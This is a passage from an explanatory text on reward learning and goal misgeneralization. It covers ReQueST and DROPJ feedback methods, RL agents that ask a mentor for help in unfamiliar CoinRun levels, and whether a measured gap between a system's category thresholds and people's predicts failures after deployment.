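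In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in the lower left of a square and avoid a trap in the upper right. It started near the goal in training and rarely came near the trap, but in the test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe position as unsafe, and its agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods collected feedback only on behaviour that had occurred in the training environment. Their reward models classified none of the unsafe positions as unsafe, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

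ReQueST can find both threshold shifts and wrong dimensions in a reward, as long as the simulator can produce cases that reveal them and the person can judge those cases. A setting in ReQueST controls the balance between informative and realistic behaviour. In the trap experiment, the researchers had to allow unrealistic jumps for the invented behaviour to reach the trap. In a car-racing game, strictly realistic behaviour worked best. Unrealistic images can be hard for a person to label.

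The user in these experiments was a program that knew the trap's exact borders. Kazantzidis and colleagues instead used human answers to test ReQueST and their own successor to it, DROPJ, in the racing game. ReQueST took over three minutes to construct each stretch of 50 steps. It needed 75 stretches to reach the best balance of score and safety, so the person had to wait about four hours in addition to spending 102 minutes labelling.

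In DROPJ, the person instead plays the game in the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes driving onto the grass on purpose. They then compare 500 pairs of clips from these drives and note which clips are unsafe, which takes about 66 minutes. Agents trained with these safety notes spent significantly less time on the grass than agents trained on preferences alone, but they also drove more slowly and scored lower.

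Scrambling 60% of the answers about harmless clips hardly changed the system's safety. But the trained car drove badly when more than about 15% of the answers about clips with unsafe driving were wrong. This is a concern for categories such as "near" and "dangerous", because people make most of their errors and disagree most on the cases that matter for the boundary.

Both methods depend on the recordings used to train the simulator. A simulator trained on empty roads cannot generate a cyclist, so a person would never label what the car does near one.

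### Requests for help

A developer can also leave some of the search until after deployment and have the agent hand over control in unfamiliar situations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this with the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in random places, acted as its supervisor. The first agent asked for help when it was unsure which move to make or, in another version, when an anomaly detector flagged the scene as unusual.

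Help improved the results, but the agent that used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask mostly asked too late. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, and typically waited until it was at the wall where the coin used to be. An agent that asked at random moments did clearly better, and about as well as the one with the anomaly detector.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The one given the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one given only the agent's internal activations asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. The researchers suggest that the agent does not represent the coin at all. If so, it cannot detect that the coin is in an unusual place.

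In a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) trained more than 2,600 policies and tested 23 methods across 19 environments for deciding when to hand over control. No method was consistently best, and all fell far short of what was possible.

Part of the difficulty is choosing a method before anyone has seen the new situations. The researchers simulated these situations by training a weak copy of the agent on only a few tasks, then having it ask the original for help on the full set of training tasks. The simulation predicted later performance fairly well but required a rough idea of how badly the original agent would do after deployment.

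A robot asks for help with unfamiliar cases, which are not always cases of mismatch. A cup at 75 cm is familiar to a robot that has seen thousands of cups at all distances.

### Does a measured mismatch predict failure?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) expresses the hope that checking whether agents follow the intended goal will help prevent the deployment of agents that would behave unexpectedly. For category boundaries, such a check can help only if a mismatch measured before deployment predicts failures afterward.

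Reddy and colleagues measured both in the trap experiment. Their result fits the claim, but they compared only reward models that recognized every unsafe position with ones that recognized none. A reward model that recognized 90% of the unsafe positions might lead to a few crashes or to many, depending on whether the agent's route passed through the other 10%.

The robot experiments with RoboReward give more graded evidence, because more accurate rewards generally led to better policies. But those experiments measured the average error over many attempts, not the position of a boundary. Brown and Young could also predict most of their agents' choices from other choices, but both sets came from the same kind of test maze.

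In the tray experiment, by contrast, the detector's error rate became outdated during training, because the robot's remaining failures were harder to recognize.

None of these studies measured the gap between a system's threshold and people's and then counted the system's failures in real use. The claim that a threshold shift predicts failure is therefore based mostly on reasoning like that in the cup example.

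The reasoning does suggest how to test it. The expected failure rate is

Σ (share of the system's outcomes at x) × (share of people who reject x)

where the sum runs over all values of x. With the earlier response curve for "within reach", 8% of people reject a cup at 50 cm, 50% at 60 cm and 92% at 70 cm. A robot that leaves a third of its cups at each distance should fail half the time, and one that leaves them all at 50 cm should fail 8% of the time. Researchers could make this forecast for a dozen robots with different thresholds, let people use the robots, and compare the forecasts with the complaints. The second factor comes from asking people. The first comes from running the complete system with its real objective, since a test of its classifier alone does not show where it will put the cup.

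### Dimensions nobody tested

Even a perfect forecast for distance covers only the conditions tested. Suppose a robot's response curve for "within reach" matches the human curve exactly on an empty table. That result doesn't show what the robot does when a monitor stands in the way, because no test included a monitor.

*Exactness at Inference* gives an example of such a gap. A second ensemble learned the same function of distance but was designed so that direction could not affect its output. Its error stayed at about 0.05 in new directions but was 4.88 at new distances, twice that of the ordinary ensemble. A tester who tried only new directions would have judged it the safer of the two.

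Testing every combination of features is rarely possible. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, there are 20 ways to change one feature of a given case and 190 ways to change two, but more than a million combinations in all. Testing all pairs would have caught the car that drove well until both colours changed, but could miss a car that fails only when three cues change together.

More tests of the same kind do not close the gap either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but not outside it. If the tests vary only what training varied, an agent with either goal will pass all of them. A single test with a cup behind a monitor can reveal an error that a thousand tests with cups on an empty table could not, although repeating the empty-table test does make the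 distance curve more precise.
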